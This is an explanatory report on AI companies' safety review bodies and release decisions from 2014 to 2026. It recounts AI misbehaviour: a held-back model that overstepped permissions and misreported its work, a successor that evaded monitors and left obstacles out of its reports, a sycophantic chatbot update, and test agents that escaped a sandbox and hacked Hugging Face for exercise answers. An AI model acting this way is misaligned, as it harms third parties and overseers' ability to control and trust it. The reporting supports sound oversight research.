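OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, starting with some cybersecurity customers. Other paying customers were to follow, but the release excluded users on the free and cheapest plans, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. A small group of testers got access to its advanced cyber abilities first, with more defenders to follow. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

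The SAG can recommend restrictions of this kind when it finds a planned release too risky. The group may have asked for them here, or the product team may have included them in its original proposal.

The main evidence of the group's involvement is one sentence in the card. According to OpenAI, an internal Safeguards Report informed both the SAG's recommendation and leadership's finding that the safeguards were good enough for a public launch. This confirms that the group made a recommendation before the launch and that leadership made the decision, as the framework provides. The sentence gives only leadership's conclusion. The natural reading is that the group agreed, but OpenAI could have written the same sentence even if the group had asked for another month of testing.

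The timing of the recommendation is also unclear. When OpenAI announced on 1 September that the safeguards were sufficient, it was still running a new round of attacks on them. By the time it published the card two days later, it had run new rounds of automated testing. The SAG may have seen these results before it advised leadership, or it may have given its advice on the understanding that the remaining tests would go well.

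OpenAI does not name the SAG or the board's Safety and Security Committee in its August statements, its 1 September announcement or the launch-day summary. Because this was a first release at the Critical level, the board committee very likely received at least a briefing, but OpenAI's statements do not describe one.

The same documents do not show whether OpenAI complied with its rule on halting development. By September, OpenAI had described what safeguards for a Critical model must achieve, which could count as specifying a standard, but it had not published a list of requirements like the one for High. It had restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical designation. A defender of OpenAI could argue that the purpose of the halt had been met because the new security requirements were in place by then. That argument would be more convincing if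 the company had published the standard and identified who approved it before training resumed.

### How OpenAI came to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan after internal safety tests. CNBC confirmed the decision, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

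The problems concerned the model's conduct more than its abilities. According to Mint, OpenAI's safety team found that the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user for permission, used outside tools when it was unsafe to do so, and inaccurately described what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas, although it had improved in others. She added that training involves a trade-off, because OpenAI wants a model to persist when a task becomes difficult, but a more persistent model may also be more willing to exceed its authority.

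These reports name the safety team that found the problems, but not the person or body that canceled the release. Under the framework, the decision belonged to the chief executive or his designate. The SAG may have found the safeguards insufficient and leadership may have agreed, or the safety team or leadership may have withdrawn the model before the SAG reviewed it. Jain manages a safety unit and could also be a member of the SAG, whose membership OpenAI does not publish, but her comments do not establish that the SAG was involved.

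The cancellation shows that OpenAI will give up a planned launch for safety reasons, even just before its annual developers' conference. But commercial considerations may have made the decision easier. OpenAI had added two other models to the GPT-6 family the week before and told reporters that more were coming soon. The company was also under close scrutiny after several incidents, so another failure could have done it more harm than a delay.

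Seven weeks later, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the next version. The blogger thezvi quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach High in AI self-improvement. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and was better at evading the monitors in some tests.

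The first of these faults resembles one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have reduced the problem enough between versions, or it may have decided that other safeguards made up for it. Readers would need GPT-6.1's results on the same tests to know which, but its release was cancelled, so it has no release report.

### Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro

Google publishes separate reports on how its models compare with the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework. When it launched Gemini 3, it released a report that explains how it tested the model and, in the words of Google's *Progress Report*, "why we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy". The company also gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from outside evaluators, including Apollo Research and Dreadnode.

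In this summary, Google attributes the decision to "we" and does not name the body that accepted the risk. The Launch Review forum has a role in approving releases, so one can reasonably infer that it approved Gemini 3. One cannot infer the same of the Responsibility and Safety Council or the AGI Safety Council, either of which might have advised the forum or had no part in the decision.

The missing name matters more under version 3.1 of Google's framework, which appeared after Gemini 3 and makes some releases depend on an unnamed "governance function". A risk report that names this function and dates its approval would let outsiders check that the step took place. If the report identifies whoever found the risk acceptable only as "we", outsiders can examine the reasons but not the procedure. OpenAI's short sentence on Astra at least separates the advisers from the people who made the decision.

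### Disagreements and abandoned releases

Six of the seven OpenAI cases above ended in a release, but that proportion is not an approval rate, because companies write system cards for models they release. The exception, GPT-6.1 Astra, is known only because journalists learned of it and OpenAI confirmed the story. A model that fails a review before the company announces it or customers hear of it would normally leave no public trace.

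Cards also describe the final state of a model and its safeguards. Suppose the SAG rejects a first proposal, staff add monitoring and restrict access, and the SAG accepts the second version. The card would describe both safeguards as features of the release, and readers could not tell that they came from the SAG's review. Astra was released 27 days after the warning about it, which was enough time for several such rounds. The SAG may therefore have more influence than the cards suggest.

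Disagreement is even harder to detect. None of the findings credited to the SAG in these cases includes a vote or a minority opinion. Because the chair has the final say, "the SAG concluded" could describe a unanimous committee or a chair who overruled most of the members. If the chief executive had rejected the group's advice, OpenAI could have truthfully published his determination that the safeguards were sufficient without mentioning the recommendation.

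The cards also change. OpenAI revised the Astra card several times in September, correcting results from a misconfigured health test and adding appendices on later products, including always-on agents powered by Astra. The change log shows these revisions, which is good practice, but the current card is not the file the SAG based its recommendation on. OpenAI keeps a fuller Safeguards Report internally and withholds some of it to avoid helping attackers. That is a good reason to withhold exploit details, but not the date of the SAG's recommendation or whether leadership followed it.

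## Reviews that were skipped, softened or dissolved, 2014 to 2025

Developers publish system cards for models they have reviewed. When a company skips a review, or someone changes the findings before decision-makers see them, the public usually learns about it from journalists, former employees or witnesses in court. The known cases range from an ethics board that Google promised in 2014 to a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

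### The ethics board promised to DeepMind

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board for the laboratory's technology. Hal Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* (2019), an article in the Economist's magazine 1843, that a confidential agreement gave the board legal control over any AGI that DeepMind built. Google DeepMind's current councils can recommend conditions for a project, but they have no comparable legal control over the technology.

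DeepMind's ethics board appears to have met only once. Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024) describes a meeting in 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, after which Google let the plan drop. Musk helped found OpenAI a few months later. In May 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating for more independence and that Google had ended the talks. A board made up mostly of senior Google executives would now review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

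These accounts come largely from unnamed people close to DeepMind. Journalists asked Google for years to name the board's members, but it never published a list, so outsiders could not tell whether the board still existed.

DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before the sale to Google. Afterwards, Google owned the laboratory and controlled whether the board met. Because the agreement was secret, nobody outside the two companies could hold Google to it. A board that depends on its parent company's goodwill may never use even strong contractual powers.

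### Google's external council of 2019

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Its eight outside members were to meet four times that year and advise on difficult questions under Google's AI Principles, such as facial recognition, but they could not block a project.

Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, was a member of Google's AI ethics council. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher who had also been named to the council, said he would not serve. Google closed the council on 4 April 2019, before it had met.

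Google announced both the council's opening and its closure, so neither is disputed. It said the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that the company would start over.

The council failed over its membership before it could give any advice, so the episode doesn't show how well outsiders would have judged Google's projects. Google had picked the members itself and had not explained its choices to its own staff's satisfaction. It had also given the council no fixed term or independent legal existence, so a few days of bad publicity were enough to end it. A staff committee avoids this problem because the company rarely publishes its members' names, but that also means outsiders cannot object to a bad choice.

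### The risk assessment of Bard

In early 2023, Google was preparing to release Bard, its competitor to ChatGPT. A safety team called Responsible Innovation reviewed products against Google's AI Principles and sent its assessments to senior executives. The team could advise against a launch, but the executives made the decision.

Two Google reviewers concluded that Bard produced inaccurate and dangerous statements, and they recommended against releasing it. Nico Grant and Karen Weise of the New York Times reported this in April 2023 in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution*. According to their sources, the team's director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from the document and played down the severity of the risks before executives saw it. Bloomberg published a similar account later that month. Google had opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain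 on 21 March.

Gennai gave the newspaper a different account. She said the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to go ahead, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in the document and listed further risks. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these internal debates.

Her reply doesn't seem to deny that the recommendation was removed. The disagreement is about whether it belonged in the document and whether her other changes weakened or strengthened the assessment. Readers would need both versions to judge that, and Google has published neither.

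Either way, one manager could edit the reviewers' evidence before it reached the people who decided on the product. Executives who received the final document had no way of knowing that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch. A more independent committee would not have known either if it had received the same document. The dissent report that OpenAI proposed in 2026 for its training runs would help, provided that the author's manager cannot rewrite it.

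### The Deployment Safety Board of Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. In an account for the British government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) dates the board's procedures to 2021, about two years before OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group.

The two companies agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached one had to go to the board before its first release or before its use in a further product. Staff prepared detailed files that explained how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, and included results from adversarial testing and, in some cases, from outside evaluators. The review also covered attempts to discover what the model could do. Microsoft then reviewed each product separately, because a product can have safeguards that the underlying model lacks. By late 2023, the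 board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

The joint board could not stop OpenAI or Microsoft on its own, although staff at both companies spoke of its "approval", which suggests a deciding body. If one company went ahead without approval, the board needed the other, or someone senior at the first, to intervene. The companies had different interests, since OpenAI developed the models and Microsoft put them into products such as the Bing search engine.

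#### The test in India

In 2022, Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing on users in India. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released (Roose, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told the New York Times in 2024 that he had been told Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. He also said that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was "acting strangely" and then did nothing to prevent a wider release.

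Microsoft at first denied this. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. The NZ Herald carried the early version of the article, which includes this denial. The denial also affected how others received the story. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* cited it while warning that anyone hoping for dramatic allegations would be disappointed.

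After the article appeared, Microsoft reversed its position. Shaw said that Bing had run a "small flight", Microsoft's term for a limited live test, which mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He said the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later.

The missing review is among the best-established facts in any of these cases, because a company has little reason to confirm a lapse that did not happen. Kokotajlo's other claim, that the board did nothing once it knew, is less certain. The later approval is consistent with that claim, but the members may also have examined the test and judged that continuing it posed little risk. Shaw's mention of a predecessor complicates the account, because Microsoft had dated the joint procedures to 2021. The board may have changed its name or form in between, and the rules in 2022 may have been less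 settled than Microsoft's later description suggests.

The test produced warnings that a reviewer could have used. Fortune (2023) reports that months before the chatbot's public launch in February 2023, an early version called a user in India, identified as Gupta, "irrelevant and doomed" and told him that nobody would believe him if he reported it. After Kevin Roose had his own disturbing exchange with the public version, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said that such behavior would be impossible to discover in a laboratory. He may well have been right, but users in India had already encountered it. Semafor criticized Microsoft for not disclosing at first the test in India or what it had learned. Gupta's exchange may not have involved GPT-4, since Microsoft has said only that the model supplied some of the results in the test.

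OpenAI may have opposed the plan. An April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz found that OpenAI had advised against the Indian test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The Wall Street Journal reported a similar warning from OpenAI about putting the unreleased model into Bing, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #12*, puts more of the blame on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for allowing the test. These accounts are compatible if OpenAI objected but did not use whatever power it had to stop Microsoft.

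Microsoft could give users access to the model before the board had seen it because the board had a right to review but no technical means of blocking a release. Engineers did not need, for example, a code from the board to switch a model on. Microsoft also counted gradual release among its safeguards for Bing, since problems can come to light while few people are affected. A more innocent possibility is that someone regarded a small live test as part of this safety work rather than as a release that needed approval.

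#### What OpenAI's directors heard

OpenAI's directors did not sit on the joint board and relied on Altman for news of it. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, he told them in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later found that it had approved only one.

Keach Hagey reported this account in the Wall Street Journal in 2025. Hagey also reported that the directors found out about the test in India when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. The Indian deployment was one of the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Altman returned within days, and Toner and others left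 the board.

Toner said in a podcast interview that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, Silicon UK reported. She also said that Altman always had a harmless-sounding explanation, until the four directors who dismissed him decided that they could no longer believe him, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Nathan, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, says in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that he found the directors did not know about the model's jailbreaks, the tricks that get around its restrictions, and had not tried the model before its early release.

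Toner voted to dismiss Altman and believed he had tried to force her off the board, so she is not a neutral witness. But her claim about the three enhancements is unusually specific. OpenAI and Microsoft should have a record of what the joint board approved, and they could settle the question by publishing it.

If Toner is right, the joint board had either withheld approval from two of the three enhancements or not yet given it, so it was not approving everything automatically. The failure was higher up, where the directors received the joint board's conclusions only through the executive they were supposed to supervise. Sending the joint board's decisions directly to every director would have exposed the discrepancy at once. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, written weeks after Altman's return, included a similar safeguard, but version 2 dropped it.

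#### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, in November 2023. Hagey's reporting made the dispute about its safety review public, and the dispute came up again in sworn testimony in spring 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk had sued in 2024, accusing Altman, OpenAI and others of betraying the company's nonprofit mission.

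Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the dispute, testified in a video deposition. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she said Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she thought Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel, according to a report by The Verge copied by Techyes. In Zvi's summary of Hagey's account, the company's head lawyer denied saying what Altman attributed to him.

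A former director, Tasha McCauley, also testified that Altman had been dishonest about GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department, according to a trial report carried by Sarkariforms. Her testimony is probably not independent confirmation, because she may have been repeating what Murati had told the board. The directors had relied heavily on Murati for information, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and another director, had built much of his file of complaints from screenshots Murati supplied.

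Murati called her criticism "completely management related" and said she had wanted Altman to lead clearly and not undermine her work. Her complaint was about being misled, not about the model being dangerous.

Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI's general reply to the lawsuit was that Musk wanted to undermine a competitor of his own AI company, xAI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used the words of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. A jury rejected the lawsuit in May, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). The case was about OpenAI's change from its original nonprofit form, and the verdict does not settle what Altman told Murati about the safety board.

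It is less clear whether OpenAI released the model without any review. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that it did, according to the Piedmont Exedra. He asked an expert witness, Schizer, to assume that this was true and that Altman had falsely told others that no review was required. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct. His answer does not help establish those facts, because he was asked to assume them.

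There was a reasonable argument for not reviewing GPT-4 Turbo, because the board had already reviewed GPT-4, and sending every revision of a model to a committee would soon overload it. Zvi, who is very critical of Altman, thought the decision to skip the review was "not crazy" and objected to the alleged lie about the lawyers. It's hard to see why the legal department's opinion should have been decisive, though, since the question was whether the new version posed new risks. The board could have answered that in a short meeting. OpenAI later gave the Safety Advisory Group the final say on whether its framework covers a model. That would prevent this dispute, provided the group is told about the model.

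Some testimony at the trial also favored OpenAI. Toner said that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. She compared building AI models to alchemy, because nobody has a clear way to test whether one is safe. Another witness, Campbell, agreed under questioning that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than xAI's, though she called this a "speculative opinion".

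### One week of testing for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The release was an early test of the company's first Preparedness Framework, under which leadership made decisions with advice from the Safety Advisory Group.

In July, the Washington Post reported that leaders had set the launch date before the tests were done and that staff had to fit the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. The sources were anonymous, but two resignations in May, the month of the launch, give some support to their account of tension over safety. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's team on the long-term control of AI, both resigned, and Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products".

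OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held said that the launch "didn't cut corners" on safety, but an unnamed representative acknowledged that the company had compressed the timetable, according to a Verge article copied by Techyes. In the Post's report, carried by the Sun Journal, the representative also said that the Preparedness team had the full support of top executives. The representative added that if the tests had found something alarming, OpenAI would have released an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

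That plan was better than the phrase "one week" suggests, because it gave leaders an option other than releasing a dangerous model or canceling the event, but it could only have worked if a week was long enough to find the problem. OpenAI's system card, published in August, rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion and low in the other three areas, which allowed the release under the rules at the time. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that staff had worked with incomplete data, and that a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. If that report is correct, the lack of time may have affected the rating.

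OpenAI's rules required tests before a release but set no minimum time for them. Once leaders have announced a date, testers have to prove that a delay is necessary, often with evidence they have not had time to collect. The committee can likewise ask for more tests, but if that would postpone a public event, its members need to be confident that the tests will find something. Barring the company from setting a launch date until the committee has the results would remove much of this pressure, but it would also make releases considerably harder to plan.

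### The flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It praised poor ideas, encouraged users' anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

Before updating a model, in a case that did not involve a safety council, OpenAI ran automated tests, compared the old and new versions on a small share of users, and asked experienced employees to try the new version. Some of these employees said its behavior felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and users in the trial seemed to like the new version, so those in charge of the release relied on those results and went ahead.

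OpenAI described the testers' doubts in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, and called its decision to launch "the wrong call". It said that its release process had no test for sycophancy, and promised to treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when the available numbers look good.

The testers' doubts counted only as advice, and a vague comment such as "slightly off" is difficult to weigh against a chart showing that users prefer the new version. Unlike the testers' judgments, the chart tended to favor flattery, because it measured whether users liked the model and people often enjoy being flattered. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which encourage the same fault.

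The Safety Advisory Group would probably not have caught the flattery by following its remit. OpenAI had published version 2 of the Preparedness Framework ten days before the update, and flattery does not fit any of the three areas it tracks. Yet a chatbot that flatters hundreds of millions of people could do real damage to some of them.

### Projects that committees refused

Review committees have also stopped projects. Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters collected several examples in *Money, mimicry and mind control* (2021), which drew on interviews with people responsible for AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM.

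A financial firm asked Google's cloud business to help it use AI to decide whom to lend money to. In 2020, a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the idea. They worried that a system trained on past lending would repeat past discrimination by race and gender. Google also blocked new features for reading people's emotions, partly because expressions differ between cultures.

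Microsoft's reviewers allowed software that imitates a person's voice, on conditions that included that person's consent. The software could restore speech to people who had lost it, but it could also help someone impersonate a politician or a relative. IBM's ethics board turned down a client who wanted a customized facial recognition system.

The article is good evidence that committees could say no and that managers sometimes accepted it, even though the companies had an obvious interest in telling these stories. It names specific projects and reports a unanimous vote in the loan case. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has ever published that much detail about a decision by its current councils.

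The refusals put less business at risk than stopping Bard or GPT-4o would have. When Google declined the lending project, it lost one possible contract and could still sell other cloud services to the same client. Bard was its response to a competitor that appeared to threaten its search business. A committee that can stop a project like the lending one may have no real chance of stopping a product like Bard, even if it has the same written powers over both.

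### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Someone who believes that a company ignored a safety review has a reason to talk to a journalist, and the journalist has a story about a product that people use. When a company quietly refuses a project, there is usually no such source or story, because the project never reaches the public, the client would prefer to stay anonymous, and the employees involved have no complaint unless they disagreed with the refusal.

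Uneven press coverage can make overrides look more common than they are. Suppose a committee objects to 20 projects over several years, and managers accept 16 of the objections and override four. If the press reports two of the overrides but only one of the accepted objections, managers will appear to override the committee two times out of three, when the real figure is one in five.

Nobody knows how often reviews were skipped, softened or dissolved at any of these companies. The cases can show that a particular kind of failure is possible, such as a manager removing a recommendation, but not how common it is.

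Some failures also stay hidden. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused and was prepared to give up about $1.7 million. Employees with more to lose, or fewer savings, may have kept quiet about similar cases. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had never taken back vested equity and would release former employees from the agreements. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who advised Kokotajlo's group, pointed out that whistleblower laws typically protect reports of illegal activity, which usually did not include skipping a voluntary safety review.

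The way each case became public also affects how much weight it can bear:

| Case | How it became public | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board | Press reports and books | Google never named the members |
| Google's external council | Google's own announcements | Google said the council could not work as intended |
| Bard | Employees speaking to newspapers | The director said she had corrected and expanded the assessment |
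| Indian test of GPT-4 | A former employee with second-hand knowledge | Microsoft denied it, then confirmed that no review had come first |
| Approvals for GPT-4, and GPT-4 Turbo | Newspaper reporting; later sworn testimony on GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI said the lawsuit was meant to undermine a competitor |
| Testing of GPT-4o | Anonymous employees | OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded a compressed timetable |
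| GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Users' complaints, then OpenAI's own account | OpenAI said it had been wrong to launch |

OpenAI appears often in this table partly because its directors dismissed the chief executive and several of them later testified under oath in a lawsuit. No comparable trial has examined release decisions at Google, Anthropic or Meta. How many failures are known at a company therefore depends a good deal on who has left it, who has sued it and how much it admits. OpenAI added a case to its own list by being candid about the April update, and a company that had quietly fixed the same fault would not appear in the table.

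## Committees and teams in the incidents and reorganizations of 2026

Most of the earlier disputes were over products that customers were using or about to use. OpenAI's accident of July 2026 happened during a test and mainly involved a model that the company never planned to release. The same summer, OpenAI rearranged the work of its Preparedness team, and Google prepared to move a responsibility team out of DeepMind. These events mostly concern tests and teams, which safety councils depend on for evidence.

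### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI measures its models' cyber abilities by giving them difficult hacking exercises in an isolated computing environment, or sandbox. In July, agents taking one of these tests got out of the sandbox and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into systems at Hugging Face, looking for answers to the exercises. An internal research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI (2026) described the research model as a prototype "never intended for public release".

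OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test because a model that refuses hacking requests will seem less capable than it is. The company acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its monitors for misbehavior were not running on the test either. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

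#### The limits of the group's remit

Judging by its wording, version 2 of the Preparedness Framework probably did not require the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to review the test in advance. The framework covers models that OpenAI plans to release and agents that substantially advance what such systems can do. The prototype was not planned for release, but it may fall into the second category. Even for a covered model, OpenAI ties its safeguard requirements at the High level to deployment. In its November statement, OpenAI classifies testing in a sandbox as research and uses "deployment" for practical use by employees or outsiders. If the word meant the same in July, the test did not trigger those requirements.

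This order makes sense for most tests, because the SAG judges a model from a report on its capabilities, which staff cannot write until they have tested the model. Under the rules, a test is a way to find out whether a model is dangerous, but in July the test itself caused the harm.

The Critical level is the exception, because OpenAI also requires safeguards while such a model is being developed. Two critics argued that the prototype belonged at that level, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). The founder of the Midas Project pointed out that the prototype had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown security flaws. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions. It later called Astra the first model it had designated as Critical, so it apparently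 never gave the prototype that rating.

The stricter rule applies only after OpenAI finds or forecasts that a model will reach Critical. If staff underestimate a model, as Pachocki said they did, they may have too little protection in place when they run the test that would correct their mistake.

The threshold also may not fit this case well. It describes what a model can do, but the attack involved many agents that shared discoveries and pooled computing power across separate tests. OpenAI thinks this made them far more capable than any one agent. A committee could have correctly rated the model below Critical and still missed the danger of running many copies of it at once.

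#### What an earlier review could have questioned

A reviewer from outside the testing team might have objected that OpenAI was giving possibly unsolvable tasks to agents that rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

The other feature was the lack of safeguards. In an experiment after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. But those protections can also hide a model's abilities, and the SAG needs to know what an attacker could do without them. OpenAI could have turned off the refusals but kept the monitors on. It believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, although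 its staff now have the benefit of hindsight.

#### Warnings before the attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs of trouble and failed to act on them. OpenAI gave the details in its technical report of 26 August:

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use an unauthorized channel to reach other agents, and saw forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not grasp the significance of the channel |
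| 27 June | A security tool detected suspicious activity, which responders traced to a cyber test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| 5 July | Responders found that an internal service had been compromised at administrator level | They repaired it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |

The responders of 27 June had linked the activity to the agents' unauthorized channel more than a week before the leaders responsible for the July response needed that information. According to OpenAI, those leaders did not know that the channel existed.

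The SAG could hardly have made the decision of 27 June, since on-call staff have to act within hours. But it could have approved the rule they followed, for example that they must stop any test in which agents communicate without permission. A committee with members from several departments is also well placed to combine such warnings. The SAG has a fast track for urgent risks, but staff first have to recognize that a problem belongs there. OpenAI admits that unexpected behavior by agents does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents.

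OpenAI also brought in two METR employees and a scientist from Redwood Research to understand how the models had behaved. They spent a total of six days at the company for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The version published by Redwood Research covers 26 June to 13 July, so it leaves out the first warnings in May and OpenAI's 19 July discovery of the attack. The company's own account remains the main source for those dates.

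#### When the committees became involved

When OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, it wrote that it was regularly briefing the board's Safety and Security Committee on its new controls. It first mentioned the SAG a week later, when it said it would finish its own review and then take the matter to both committees under the Preparedness Framework.

On 26 August, OpenAI wrote that its investigation and repairs had "been subject to review" through its safety governance processes, and described the two committees. This is fairly good evidence that the SAG took part after the incident, but it does not show what the group recommended or whether it changed anything. The company had to stop some of its research systems immediately, so the group's formal review probably came after the most urgent decisions.

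#### New duties after the incident

OpenAI has since added several layers of review to work that takes place before a release.

| Announced | Duty | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as Sol | Automated monitors, with safety, security and research staff on call |
| 26 August | Define which behavior staff must report, who responds, and who can stop or restart a run | Incident responders, under rules still in development |
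| 26 August | Test alignment in models that only employees use | Research and safety staff |
| 28 September | Write safety documentation for frontier training runs | Training teams, with senior leaders who can veto a run |
| November | Assess models during training and internal use | Four outside organizations |
| 18 November | Pass a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before outside use | OpenAI, whose findings "may be reviewed" with the SAG |

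Most of these duties fall to the people who run or monitor the systems, which is appropriate for a danger that can develop overnight. None clearly requires the SAG to approve a hazardous test beforehand. The November reviews take place when a model leaves the research stage, but the July test happened during that stage. OpenAI also checks its protections during research, so a similar test would now have much stronger security and monitoring, though the SAG still might not review it.

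OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work being monitored. Research managers will therefore have a reason to ask for exceptions, and a committee outside the research department would be well placed to judge those requests.

OpenAI told reporters that the August safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A week later, the company wrote that it was responding to both the incident and its other main concern, Astra's cyber abilities.

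The outside assessments come closest to reviewing the kind of work that went wrong. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, and METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised. If the SAG receives the assessors' findings directly, it could have evidence that has not passed through OpenAI's managers.

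California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous "without proper oversight", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out over a problem every major laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Because the state is suing under public nuisance and unfair competition law, OpenAI would probably gain little by proving that its own framework did not require a committee to review the test.

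### OpenAI's Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, while the company was still investigating the attack. OpenAI told The Next Web, which had relayed the report, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Its spokesperson said the leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

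The two accounts are closer than they sound. The Financial Times also reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cyber, and OpenAI does not dispute this. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The two accounts disagree on whether these people still form a team, which would normally have its own manager and budget. The spokesperson's statement mentions neither a separate budget nor a head of Preparedness. OpenAI's description is fair if the three groups still plan their tests together, but the newspaper's is better if they work in separate teams and share only a senior boss.

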